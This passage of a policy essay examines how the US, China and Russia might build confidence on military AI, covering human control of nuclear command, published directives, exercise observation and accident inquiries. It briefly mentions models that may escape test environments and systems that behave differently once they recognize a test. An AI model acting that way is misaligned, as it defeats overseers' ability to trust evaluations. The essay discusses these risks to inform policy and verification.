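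Later Chinese statements were broader. In March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman called for human control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he had a reason to present China as the more careful power. China's disarmament ambassador repeated the principle at a UN meeting in June. But both China and the United States have declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

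The Chinese account of Xi's September meeting with Trump affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This statement went beyond nuclear weapons but did not explain what control required. In November, AsiaOne reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, the two leaders had agreed military AI decisions should involve humans, but involvement could mean much less than control.

Russia then seemed about to join. On 11 November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. The war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda for the Shenzhen summit, and negotiators had turned to subjects on which they might agree, including AI in nuclear command.

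The summit on 19 November produced no such commitment, judging by the Arms Control Association's account. In their joint statement, the three presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing those risks. The rest of the statement covered matters such as UN reform, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court.

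The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the AI talks may have been less advanced than it suggested. The presidents may also have left the subject to the new dialogue, which could easily cover it.

Sun suggests that the 2024 principle be strengthened, extended to other strategic systems and adopted by more nuclear powers, including Russia, before detailed military talks begin. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and suggests that specialists break down the path to a nuclear decision into steps and look for the risks in each. That analysis would be more useful than another endorsement of the principle, because two years after the Biden–Xi understanding the nuclear powers still have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop". Kimball notes that they have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice.

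It is also unclear which officials would hold such talks. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility, and the Treasury leads the new AI dialogue. None of the officials publicly linked to that dialogue commands forces that use these systems, whereas the main speakers in Vienna commanded forces or advised those who did.

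### What could take the place of tanks

In 1990, officers could check a general's speech against the number of tanks his country kept near the border. Kahl argues that this is harder with AI because the same software may run on both civilian and military networks, and an observer usually cannot tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI.

Published directives are the easiest evidence to obtain, though they do not prove that anyone follows them. The Pentagon's rule requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Chinese analysts can read it and notice when it changes. In 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*. Qi describes China's main published documents on military AI as setting out principles, such as prudence and human control, which give a foreign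 reader less to check.

Test procedures could show how a military applies its rules. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a 2023 American declaration on military AI that called on states to keep documentation their own defense personnel can audit. A foreign government would learn only that auditors exist unless the two sides also discussed what the auditors look for and what happens when a system fails.

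Observing exercises would come closer to what officers could see in 1990. Kahl proposes advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, followed by reports on the safety lessons. The 2014 US–Chinese memorandum already allows each side to invite observers, who could see whether a drone stops when its operator tells it to and what it does when it loses its radio link. But the host would choose the conditions and could load different software the next day.

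A public display may have the opposite effect. At its parade in September 2025, China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets designed to accompany piloted aircraft. QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) interprets the parade as a message about seeking battlefield advantage, and observers in Washington saw it the same way. The parade did not show which decisions Chinese commanders would leave to the machines.

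The best substitute may be a change in nuclear posture that gives leaders more time. Kimball wants nuclear powers to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would ease the time pressure that makes AI in nuclear command dangerous. Like the Soviet troop withdrawals of 1990, such a change would reduce the danger by itself, because a president who did not have to decide within minutes would have time to question a computer's advice, however good or bad the software. A rival could see some of the necessary changes, such as fewer missiles on alert. But China already promises no first use and the United States has long refused to, so American officials would probably treat the proposal as a Chinese demand in new wording.

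### Sharing tests without revealing weaknesses

Kahl accepts that the openness needed to build confidence may create real weaknesses or fears of espionage, and that either could keep governments from taking part. If the U.S. Navy told China that American ship-recognition software made many more mistakes in heavy rain, Chinese commanders might be glad the Americans had found the fault, but they would also know when to attack. They could train their crews to exploit the fault or disguise ships to cause the same mistake in good weather.

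He proposes sharing principles and procedures instead of code. The Navy could explain, without revealing any test scores, that it tests recognition software at night and in bad weather, repeats the tests after every update, and requires approval from an officer outside the project. Chinese officers could ask what counts as an update, or whether a commander can skip the tests in wartime. The Navy would have to give consistent answers year after year, much as European governments did about their military budgets after 1990. This would show whether the Navy was careful, but not how good the software was.

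Other specialists would begin with less sensitive material. At a Brookings event in October 2026, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on shared problems, such as how to build test environments that a powerful model cannot escape. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need.

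Sheehan also mentioned systems that may behave differently once they recognize a test. Because of this, a government could honestly share good test results and still be wrong about how its system will behave in a crisis. Comparing ways to detect such behavior would help both countries without exposing a particular weapon. It could also help a rival build more reliable weapons, but each side has some interest in that, because an enemy drone that goes out of control endangers everyone near it.

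Investigations after an accident would require more openness. Jiang suggests the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization as a possible model. Under its rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the inquiry, the countries that registered and built the aircraft may take part, and the purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. An inquiry into a failed military drone would need records of what the software detected, what it recommended and what its operator did. Sun's error logs could supply them, but the drone's owner would have to hand them over. The Soviet Union recovered the flight recorders from Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983 and kept them secret until 1992, although they came from another country's civilian aircraft.
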